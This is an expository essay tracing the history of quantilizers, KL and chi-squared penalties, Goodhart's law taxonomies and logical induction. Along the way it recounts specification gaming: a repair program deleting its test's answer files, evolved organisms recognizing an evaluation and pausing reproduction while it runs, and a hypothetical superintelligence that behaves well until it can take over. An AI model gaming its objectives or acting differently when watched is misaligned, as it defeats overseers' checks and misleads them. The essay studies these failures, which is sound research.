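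A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could produce the flawed output at most once in 10 billion attempts, so the error would add at most 0.0001 to its average score. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposed replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*. (Dragan also co-wrote the off-switch game paper.) Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π(*y*)/ρ(*y*) instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1, so an output that has become 5,000 times as likely counts for far more than it does under KL. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99. A policy with the same divergence can raise the probability of the 1-in-10,000 disaster to about 10%, compared with 57% under the KL limit and 1% under the quantilizer. If a disaster starts at 1 in a million, such a policy can raise its probability to about 1%.

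Chi-squared divergence also limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the proxy. Moving from the base distribution to the new policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation under the base distribution, multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence gives no such limit when errors are heavy-tailed. The chi-squared limit assumes much less than Taylor's guarantee about the direction of the errors, which can be positive or negative, but it requires their standard deviation to be finite.

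Laidlaw and colleagues compared the situations that policies end up in as well as the actions they take in each. This matters because a long series of small changes can lead an agent somewhere the trusted policy never goes, as in the share trader example. In four realistic settings, including training a language model from human feedback, they found their method prevented exploitation of the proxy better than the usual KL penalty.

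Best-of-*n* can get worse with more computation. As *n* grows, the cap of *n* rises with it, and the winning output is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model has overrated. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this happens when *n* is large. They also proposed a "pessimistic" method that draws many samples but holds back from the highest scores, and proved that the method's performance does not get worse with more samples.

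Their method approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. That policy gives no probability to outputs that score below a threshold. It multiplies the original probability of each output above the threshold by an amount proportional to how far the output's score exceeds the threshold. A quantilizer also has a threshold, but it multiplies the probability of every output above it by the same factor. If scores have a maximum, the pessimistic policy also limits how much more likely any output can become. Learning theorists thus arrived at a guarantee very similar to Taylor's by studying how best-of-*n* fails.

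### From control theory to language models

Todorov introduced the central formula of KL control in 2007. Control theory is the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft and robot arms, and in Todorov's version the controller is penalized for making the system move differently from how it would move by itself. To save computation, Todorov measured that difference by KL divergence, which made the equations linear and much easier to solve. Kappen, Rawlik and their colleagues developed the method further in 2012 by treating control as a form of statistical inference.

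These researchers had the mathematics of the KL penalty before Taylor's work, but used different reference policies. Jaques and colleagues explain that Rawlik's method compares a policy with its own previous version, to stop it from changing too quickly. A method that Fox and colleagues published in 2015 compares the policy with one that chooses uniformly at random, to correct a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Neither method uses the reference policy as a model of behavior that people trust.

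Taylor did this in theory in 2015, with a distribution of human actions as the base. Jaques and colleagues did it in working software 14 months after Taylor's post. They kept a fixed copy of their melody network and penalized a second copy for departing from it during later training. They also applied the method to a network that designs drug-like molecules.

Jaques and colleagues were responding to problems in their own field. Networks trained only on data produced wandering tunes and repeated the same note too often, and earlier attempts to improve such networks with rewards had overwritten what they first learned. The paper surveys related work in translation, music, chemistry and control theory, but does not mention AI safety research. This is about the clearest case of independent discovery in the comparison.

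In 2019 Jaques and another group of coauthors applied KL control to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog*. They wanted a chatbot to learn from a fixed set of recorded conversations, without testing replies on people. A system that learns this way often overestimates the value of replies that aren't in the recordings, because no data corrects it. Penalizing divergence from a model of probable replies reduced this error. By then, Jaques and colleagues were using KL control against a problem very similar to the one quantilizers address, which is that an agent's estimates are least reliable for unusual actions.

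Ziegler and colleagues wrote later that year that they were following both of these papers. They gave three purposes for the penalty. It kept the model's outputs varied, kept them within the range where the reward model's scores were valid, and kept the text coherent and on topic, which the raters had not been asked to judge. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words that the reward model scored highly. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere later used the penalty when training chatbots from human feedback.

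Quantilizers are also meant to keep outputs within the range where scores are valid, and some of OpenAI's researchers knew of Taylor's work. Ziegler and colleagues didn't cite Taylor in their paper, but two of them, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had cited the quantilizer paper in a 2016 survey of AI safety problems. In a 2019 online exchange, Christiano suggested "something like quantilizing" to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its evaluator, and proposed doing it with a KL constraint.

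Christiano therefore saw the two methods as versions of one idea at about the time OpenAI adopted the KL penalty. Quantilizers may have had some influence, for instance by helping the team recognize more quickly what the penalty was good for. But this is weak evidence that the penalty came from quantilizers. The team named a different source, which already contained the formula and most of the reasons for using it, and they would have had to find some way to keep the model close to the original anyway because of the gibberish.

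### How far ahead was Taylor?

These estimates are again editorial judgments, and they differ greatly between the method and the guarantee.

MIRI's lead time for the general method of optimizing while staying close to trusted behavior is 0 to 1 year, and probably close to 0. Jaques and colleagues reached the method through control theory, and OpenAI took it from them. The lead time would be a full year only if Christiano's and Amodei's knowledge of quantilizers led OpenAI to adopt the penalty noticeably sooner. That is possible, but nothing in their paper suggests it.

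A reasonable range for the worst-case guarantee and the proof that quantilizers are the best way to achieve it is 3 to 9 years from September 2015.

The low end is plausible because the mathematics already existed in other fields. By the early 2000s, mathematicians who study financial risk had shown that the average of the best or worst fraction *q* of outcomes equals the most extreme average possible without making any outcome more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. This is essentially Taylor's optimality theorem without an agent. Differential privacy, a method for protecting people whose records are in a database, has used a cap on probability ratios since 2006 for a similar reason, to limit how much more likely any harm can become. In 2018 and 2019, several groups began to restrict agents trained on recorded data to actions that the data covered. One of these groups could have borrowed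 the stronger cap on probability ratios if it had wanted a guarantee against unknown costs.

The high end reflects how long it took anyone to publish a close substitute. *Catastrophic Goodhart* appeared nearly nine years after Taylor's post, and the work on chi-squared penalties and pessimistic sampling appeared at about the same time or slightly later. Kwa and colleagues belonged to an alignment community that already knew about quantilizers, so their paper is poor evidence of when outsiders would have reached the idea. The work of Huang and colleagues is better evidence, because they started from a practical problem with best-of-*n* that any language model developer could notice.

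Taylor's lead in publishing the guarantee has made much less difference to how people build AI systems. Developers mostly adopted KL penalties and best-of-*n*, and best-of-*n* caps how much more likely any output can become, whether or not its users know the theorem. They could have learned from Taylor in 2015 that a KL penalty has no such cap. The people at OpenAI who knew both methods were best placed to use that warning, and they chose the penalty, which was far easier to train with.

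## Did the work on Goodhart's law add anything to the lists of systems gaming their objectives?

Garrabrant divided the failures described by Goodhart's law into four kinds and suggested a remedy for each. Economists, statisticians and programmers had already described all four, some of them decades earlier. The lists of specification gaming, by contrast, collected real cases of machines that met a stated objective but defeated its purpose. MIRI therefore deserves no credit for the warning that this could happen and very little for the evidence, but the taxonomy was useful, and other people might have taken a few years longer to produce one.

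### Warnings before the lists

In 1975, Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". British officials had found that interest rates predicted the demand for money fairly well, but the relation broke down when they tried to use it to set policy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the same decade that the more officials rely on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it tracks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably made the point first. Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published an article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for research.

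Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this kind of story mathematically in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, for example, the teacher will spend more time on test preparation and less on making children curious, and the school may do better to pay a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom propose weakening the incentive when the measure leaves out something important.

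James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint even if nobody cheats or neglects anything, an effect they called the *optimizer's curse*. If three projects are all really worth 0, and an honest analyst's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85, because the analyst picks the project whose error happened to be highest.

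Programmers saw the same problem in their programs. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, written in the early 1980s, gave credit to rules of thumb that helped produce good ideas, and one rule gained a top rating by adding its own name to the credits of ideas that other rules had found. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

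### Garrabrant's four kinds

Garrabrant posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on 30 December 2017, and he and Manheim turned it into a paper. Both versions distinguish what somebody wants (the goal *G*) from what they can measure and select for (the proxy *M*).

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse in general form. The proxy is the goal plus random error, *M* = *G* + *X*, so choosing a high *M* also means choosing a high *X*. If *G* and *X* are independent and follow bell curves, and the error averages zero, then the expected goal value for an option that scores *m* is

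E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = μ + (*m* − μ) × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*))

where μ is the average and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose an employer tests applicants whose true ability averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the test's error also has a standard deviation of 10. The two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half, and half of any apparent advantage is real. An applicant who scores 130 has an expected ability of 115. The best of 100 applicants will score about 135 on average and have an ability of about 118, while an employer who could see ability directly would get 125.

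The top scorer is still the best bet, which is why Garrabrant calls this kind of Goodhart effect the most benign. It is also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. An employer can use one test to choose a recruit and a second test, with independent errors, to estimate how well that recruit will perform.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's mathematical example is a correlated proxy and goal with a limit on the possible outcomes. Suppose both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and no possible outcome lies outside a circle of radius 5. Selecting for a higher proxy raises the goal at first, and the average goal value peaks at about 2.7, when the proxy is around 3.7. Beyond that, unlike in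 the regressional case, selecting for a higher proxy lowers the average goal value, because the circle caps the goal at lower and lower values. At a proxy value of 5, the only possible goal value is 0.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from changing the proxy directly. Choosing students with high grades is a reasonable way to find able ones, but a teacher who rewrites the grades doesn't make anybody more able. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a planner who puts up windmills wherever a model predicts strong wind. Enough windmills in one place slow the wind, and the model becomes wrong. This can happen even if the planner understood the wind correctly beforehand.

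*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with a different goal. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. In a subtler case in the paper, the agent acts first and then benefits from the regulator's own selection. The regulator's proxy is its goal plus an irrelevant factor *X*, which is positive as often as negative. The agent promotes options for which its own goal multiplied by *X* is large. Some of these suit the agent and have a positive *X*, but others don't suit it and have a negative *X*, so the agent seems to gain nothing. The regulator then keeps only the options with high proxy scores. Most of these have a positive *X*, so the promoted options that remain are mostly the ones that suit the agent.

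Garrabrant illustrated all four kinds with basketball:

| Kind | Basketball example | Older names | Remedy Garrabrant suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player | Regression to the mean, winner's curse, optimizer's curse | Still choose the top score, but expect less; find a more accurate proxy |
| Extremal | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Extrapolation, out-of-sample prediction | Stop short of extreme scores, for instance with a quantilizer |
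| Causal | Practicing basketball doesn't make anyone taller | Correlation without causation | Check that the proxy causes the goal before changing it |
| Adversarial | Hopeful players lie about their height | Campbell's law, gaming the system | Keep the proxy secret; no good remedy against a very capable adversary |

Garrabrant himself supplied several of the older names, including the three for the regressional kind. He thought the adversarial kind was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, since banks and borrowers react to what a central bank does. The 1991 model of the teacher is also largely an example of the adversarial kind.

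### What the lists collected

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made *reward hacking* one of its five research problems. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well on the formal objective without doing what the designer intended. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. They also cited real cases, including an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

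They rejected the view that each such case is just one designer's mistake, and gave six general causes:

- The agent sees only part of what matters.
- A complicated system has more bugs to exploit.
- A learned reward can be badly wrong for unusual inputs.
- A proxy stops tracking the goal under strong optimization, which they called Goodhart's law.
- The reward feeds on itself, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type.
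- The agent can tamper with whatever computes the reward.

In their example of the fourth cause, designers reward a robot for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, and the robot pours the bleach down the drain. So a classification of causes, with about ten suggested remedies, existed 18 months before Garrabrant's.

The largest set of documented cases came from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories. They received 90 and printed 32, which the people involved had checked. Only some are failures, and the others include results that were better than anyone had expected or that resemble biology. But Lehman and colleagues judged that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers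 meant to select for and what they did select for.

One of their stories comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and wanted them to move across the ground. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, rather than legs or a snake-like wriggle, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the clock started. Peter Krcah later had similar trouble when he bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their center of gravity. Some evolved into towers that didn't move. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which scored nearly ten times better by toppling head first and swinging its foot into the air.

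Another story concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and keeping the versions that do best on a set of tests. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with no correct output to compare against, the test gave that program and all the others full marks. When other researchers used GenProg to fix a sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

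Krakovna's list, from April 2018, mostly compiles earlier lists. She took 30 examples from Lehman's group, Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, put them in a common format, and let anyone submit more. About 20 new ones arrived later. She included clear cases of gaming and left out behavior that was merely surprising.

### Evidence and explanation

A list shows that the failure really happens and that it happens to competent people. Krakovna found that people who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer can just close the loophole. That reply is correct for one loophole, as Sims's fix shows, but it is much less convincing after 50 examples. One person who used the list recalled often having to invent an example mid-conversation, and could now point to real ones.

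But neither list shows how often machines game their objectives. People sent Lehman and colleagues the stories they found memorable, and the organizers chose the best of them. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous discoveries has the same weakness. Lehman and colleagues suggested a survey to find out how often gaming actually happens.

A taxonomy can explain why a failure happened and which remedy to try. Sims's creatures are a fairly clear extremal case. Among ordinary animals, speed goes with good legs, but a tall enough body can cover ground by falling. Averaging several noisy measurements of speed is a sensible response to a regressional problem, but it would have made no difference here because the creatures really were moving fast. The remedies can also conflict. Garrabrant recommended stopping short of the highest scores to avoid extremal failure. His one idea against a clever adversary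 was to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that the adversary has no room to add anything, although he stressed that this was not a good plan.

The deleted files, one of the best-known cases on the lists, are harder to classify, and two people using the taxonomy could reasonably disagree about them. If the program counts as the one pursuing the goal, this is causal Goodhart, because the program changed the measurement without changing what it was meant to measure. If the researchers are pursuing the goal and the program is an agent responding to their incentives, it is adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge the same ambiguity in their example of a teacher who changes grades.

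The lists also contain examples that the taxonomy lacked. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and thought most AI systems did not act in environments where it would matter. The researchers who saw the deleted files had already published such an example in 2010.

His AI example of the adversarial kind was a hypothetical superintelligence that behaves well until it has enough power to take over. Charles Ofria had encountered a primitive version in research published in 2001. He wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he paused the simulation at each mutation, tested the mutant separately, and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test by its inputs and stop reproducing while it lasted. When Ofria made the inputs look normal, the organisms began to sometimes skip the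 tasks that sped up their reproduction, so many passed the test by chance. Selection against the test produced these behaviors without any planning by the organisms.

### Who knew whom

Lehman and colleagues trace the idea for their paper to a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a laboratory at Michigan State University more than a decade earlier, so they did not need MIRI to prompt it. They wanted to save stories researchers had passed on by word of mouth, and to persuade biologists that simulated evolution can be as inventive as natural evolution. For the general principle they cite Campbell and Goodhart. A later revision of the paper cites a MIRI report, but only when discussing what the stories mean for AI safety. One contributor, Marc Schoenauer, co-wrote a 1999 paper called "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers", so people in the field had been writing about the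 problem for nearly twenty years.

Krakovna was much closer to MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Victoria Krakovna* says that she became convinced of the importance of AI safety through the rationality community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists her at a workshop on decision theory in June 2015 and another on machine learning in August 2016. The topics of the second included a formal model of Goodhart's law that would lead to milder optimization, and Hadfield-Menell and Christiano also attended. She had therefore probably heard MIRI's thinking on the subject 20 months before she published her list. But she didn't need it to compile the list. Other people had found and summarized the cases, and Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours creating and maintaining the list.

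Amodei and colleagues fall in between. They thank Taylor and Krakovna and cite MIRI's earlier work on agents that tamper with their rewards, which they call more philosophical than their own. Two of them, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended MIRI workshops by 2013. The paper's evidence came mostly from evolved hardware, video games and advertising.

Theoretical work on reward hacking is older than the taxonomy, and Amodei and colleagues already cited some of it in 2016. Two later theoretical papers cite the taxonomy without using it much. In one of them, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a proxy leaves out some of what people care about. In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People value the sum of the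 four, but the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and designers tell the system to maximize only the first two. The system may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the total to 20, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions on preferences and resources, optimizing any fixed and incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, provided the features it omits can fall far enough. They mention Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms in one sentence. Their framework draws more on the economics of contracts that can't cover every situation, which Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had applied to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. That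 paper appeared in April 2018, the same month as Krakovna's list.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, because although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

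Such safe proxies are rare. If the agent can randomize its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Skalse and colleagues cite the taxonomy for the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and Krakovna's list for examples, but their proof uses neither. A proxy can be hackable even if nobody finds the hack, so *Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as hacking only when it does worse than a trusted base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the two definitions and proves that its method prevents hacking under the second.

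Researchers still cite both the lists and the taxonomy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical treatment, cites Manheim and Garrabrant alongside Goodhart and Amodei. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) cites *Specification gaming* (2020), the article in which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined the term for DeepMind. These citations show that people found both useful as references, but not that the later results depended on them.

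*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, draws more clearly on Garrabrant's categories, which it uses to discuss its results. They trained language models to score well on a proxy reward model and measured the results with a better "gold" model that stood in for human judgment. As an example of the causal kind, they suggested that a proxy might learn to reward long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and the language model would then write longer answers that were no more informative. They did not expect to see the adversarial kind, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Hilton had attended two MIRI workshops, in 2013 and 2015.

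### Relabeling or unifying?

The case that the taxonomy only relabels old ideas is strong. Each kind has an older name, and statisticians had better mathematics for the regressional one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI's own survey of its research problems, relates the difference between the first two kinds to the classical distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories don't match what Goodhart or Campbell originally described. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the original law doesn't seem to be about regressional effects, that a definition broad enough to include them covers a great deal, and that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use.

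Later mathematics has also made Garrabrant's four categories less distinct. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the regressional formula, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, selection is only less effective than it looks. But if very large errors are common enough, more common than very large values of the goal, then among the top scores a higher proxy goes with a lower goal. (The same property of errors can make a KL penalty ineffective.) So the regressional kind, which Garrabrant called the most benign, can do serious damage when extreme errors are common enough, and his categories don't separate those cases from the mild ones.

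The argument for unification is that knowledge of the separate pieces was scattered across fields. A statistician who knew about regression to the mean, an economist who knew about incentives and an engineer who knew about extrapolation might each have attributed every failure to the cause they knew and applied the wrong remedy. Amodei and colleagues knew a good deal about all three, but still treated Goodhart's law as one cause among six. Several of their other causes fit inside Garrabrant's scheme. A learned reward that goes wrong on unusual inputs is an extremal failure, and tampering with a sensor is a causal one.

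*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates the practical benefit. If the true score rises and then falls, researchers can rule out simple regressional error as the whole explanation, because when errors follow a bell curve, it shrinks the gain but never reverses it. People outside alignment research also used the classification. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes all four kinds before discussing real-world harms from metrics.

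The better view is that the work on Goodhart's law unified the lists of examples, though the achievement was modest. Garrabrant and Manheim made old ideas easier to use together, which deserves credit even though the ideas were not new. They proved no theorem that later work needed, and engineers were already fixing individual failures without the taxonomy.

### How much sooner did the warning, the evidence and the classification come?

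These ranges are editorial judgments, like those for the other pairs.

MIRI's lead time for the warning is 0 to 1 year, and almost certainly 0. Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr had published it in the 1970s, and programmers had seen the problem in machines before MIRI existed. The range extends to 1 year because conversations with MIRI's researchers may have made Amodei and colleagues take the problem seriously slightly earlier.

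The estimated delay for the evidence is also 0 to 1 year. Lehman and colleagues had their idea independently, and the cases came from laboratories with no connection to agent foundations. Krakovna's list might have appeared up to a year later if she had never attended a MIRI workshop. A longer delay is hard to defend because the list took about ten hours of work and at least three other people had already started lists.

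The classification has a lead time of 1 to 5 years from December 2017. The case for 1 year is that several people were sorting these failures at the time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, November 2017) divided safety problems into those where the agent has the wrong objective and those where it has the right one but fails to cope with its surroundings. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, June 2018) sorted the sources of misalignment, with examples and a remedy for each. Neither paper separated the statistical mechanisms as Garrabrant did, but Manheim, who was not on MIRI's staff, had written an essay on Goodhart's law and the difficulty of measurement in June 2016 and could well have produced something similar alone.

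The case for 5 years is that no one else is known to have put the four mechanisms side by side in that time, although the ideas behind them were old and the lists had made the subject popular. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed a vocabulary for their experiments in October 2022, they used Garrabrant's. By then they had data showing the true score rising and falling, and Skalse and colleagues had published a formal definition, so researchers would have had both the means and a strong reason to separate harmless error from error that makes things worse.

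## What did Gaifman and later logicians have before logical induction?

By the mid-1960s logicians had worked out what fully consistent probabilities for mathematical sentences look like, and by 1967 statisticians and philosophers were pointing out that no real reasoner could have them. Neither group produced an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims nobody has yet proved or refuted. Abram Demski began working toward one in 2009, and the MIRI researchers who continued that work took their definition of consistency from Gaifman.

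### Betting on a digit of π

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described an awkward consequence of the theory of probability he had helped develop. Anyone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the bet is worth.

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ as an example. Nobody has calculated it, and most people would give each possible value a probability of about 10%. But the digit isn't random, and standard probability theory does not allow this answer.

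*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why with a similar example. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is a 7. "The digit is 7" is then a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give "the digit is 7" a probability of zero.

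The problem of *logical omniscience* is that probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The theory works well for a coin tossed out of sight, because no amount of thinking will show how the coin landed. But a reasoner can learn a digit of π only by thinking, and the theory doesn't describe a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking.

### Coherent assignments

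The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, but his language was too simple to express "every" or "some". Łoś and Gaifman extended the idea to first-order logic, which has both and can express the usual statements of arithmetic. There is a small disagreement about who did this first. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, describe Łoś's version as a later variant of Gaifman's, while most other histories cite a 1955 paper by Łoś.

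A *coherent assignment* gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1 and follows two rules:

- Every theorem gets 1.
- If the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Other familiar laws follow from these. For example, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, because the two can't both be true and "one or the other is true" is a theorem.

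Gaifman's theorem describes every coherent assignment. A *model* of some axioms is a mathematical world in which they all hold. Suppose the axioms leave two sentences, A and B, unsettled but prove that A implies B. There are three kinds of model: those where both are true, those where only B is true, and those where neither is. If these have weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, A has probability 0.2 and B has probability 0.7. Any such weighting produces a coherent assignment. The theorem adds the less obvious converse, that every coherent assignment comes from such a weighting.

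The theorem also shows which uncertainty coherence allows. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic, if they are consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. Some models of the axioms therefore contain extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones and make the sentence "these axioms are consistent" false, so a coherent assignment can give that sentence a probability of 60%. But the axioms settle every digit of π, so each digit is the same in every model and a coherent reasoner must be certain of it.

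Gaifman also studied what is now called the *Gaifman condition*. It requires the probability of "every number has this property" to equal the limit of the probabilities that the first ten numbers have it, the first hundred, and so on. This excludes the strange extra numbers. Gaifman and Snir built the condition into their definition of probability, so every sentence of pure arithmetic gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

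Gaifman and Snir modeled uncertainty about the world, such as whether the 13th toss of a coin came up heads. They weren't trying to model uncertainty about mathematics, which their framework treats as fixed. They proved that, under certain conditions, two people's probabilities almost surely converge as evidence accumulates if neither assigns zero probability to anything the other considers possible. They also proved that a probability assignment that rules out fewer hypotheses in advance has to be more complex to define.

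### Why no program can calculate one

A short argument shows that no program can calculate a coherent assignment that is certain of arithmetic's axioms. Suppose such a program existed. Then another program, D, could use it to calculate the probability of the sentence "D outputs 1", since a standard trick lets programs refer to their own code. D outputs 0 if that probability is above one half, and 1 otherwise.

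Every answer is wrong. If the answer is 0.8, D outputs 0, and one can prove this from the axioms by following D's run step by step. "D outputs 1" is therefore refutable, and a coherent assignment would have given it probability 0. If the answer is 0.3, D outputs 1, which is also provable, so the probability should have been 1.

A program can still produce guesses that approach a coherent assignment. For example, it can go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless it has found a contradiction with the axioms and the sentences already accepted. Whenever it finds a new contradiction, it revises the list. Its guess for any given sentence eventually stops changing, and the final list is a coherent assignment that uses only 0 and 1. Logicians had known since about 1930 how to complete a theory by taking sentences one at a time in a fixed order.

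But convergence guarantees nothing about the guesses along the way. The program could give "the digit is 7" a probability of 99% for a trillion years and correct itself only after calculating the digit. Gaifman's theory describes only the beliefs of somebody who has thought forever, so it gives no standard for judging beliefs formed after an hour of thought.

Logicians had good reasons to want the Gaifman condition, but it took the assignments they studied even further from anything a computer can do than coherence alone requires. A coherent assignment that meets the condition and is certain of arithmetic's axioms gives a complete list of arithmetical truths. Alfred Tarski had shown that no formula of arithmetic can define such a list. Since a formula can define anything that a program's guesses converge to, no program's guesses can converge to the list.

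### Letting a reasoner miss some implications

I. J. Good, whose theorem about free information underlies the off-switch game, recognized the problem of omniscience in 1950. He proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners, whose probabilities can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player who studies a position for ten minutes may become more confident in a move without learning anything new about the board. Good had the right kind of probability in mind, but he had no general algorithm for calculating it.

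Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" appeared in 1967 alongside Savage's paper. Hacking proposed that people need to respect an implication only once they know about it. A person who hasn't calculated the digit of π can then rationally give 7 a probability of 10%, but could also give it 90%, because the rule constrains beliefs only after somebody has found the relevant proof. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open what to believe about a connection one suspects but hasn't proved.

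Hacking also questioned the main argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone whose probabilities break them can be talked into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The philosopher Eells objected in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that this standard is implausibly strict. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anybody who offers odds of 10%, just by knowing a fact that the other person doesn't. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker standard, and logical induction also starts from one. Garrabrant and colleagues judged Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but called their own approach quite similar in spirit.

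Other philosophers came to the problem of logical omniscience through a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915, Einstein explained a discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists counted this as strong support for general relativity. But an ideal reasoner would have taken the orbit into account from the start, so it could not raise the theory's probability later. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), replied that the new information was the logical fact that the theory implies the orbit, and that a realistic reasoner can be uncertain about such facts.

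The philosopher David Corfield gave a mathematical version of this in a comment on Yuan's post. Suppose you are 50% sure of your formula for the area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that, when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of the ring, but not that your formula would produce it. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass this test anyway, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The calculation is sound, but Garber's approach doesn't supply the 50% or the 10%.

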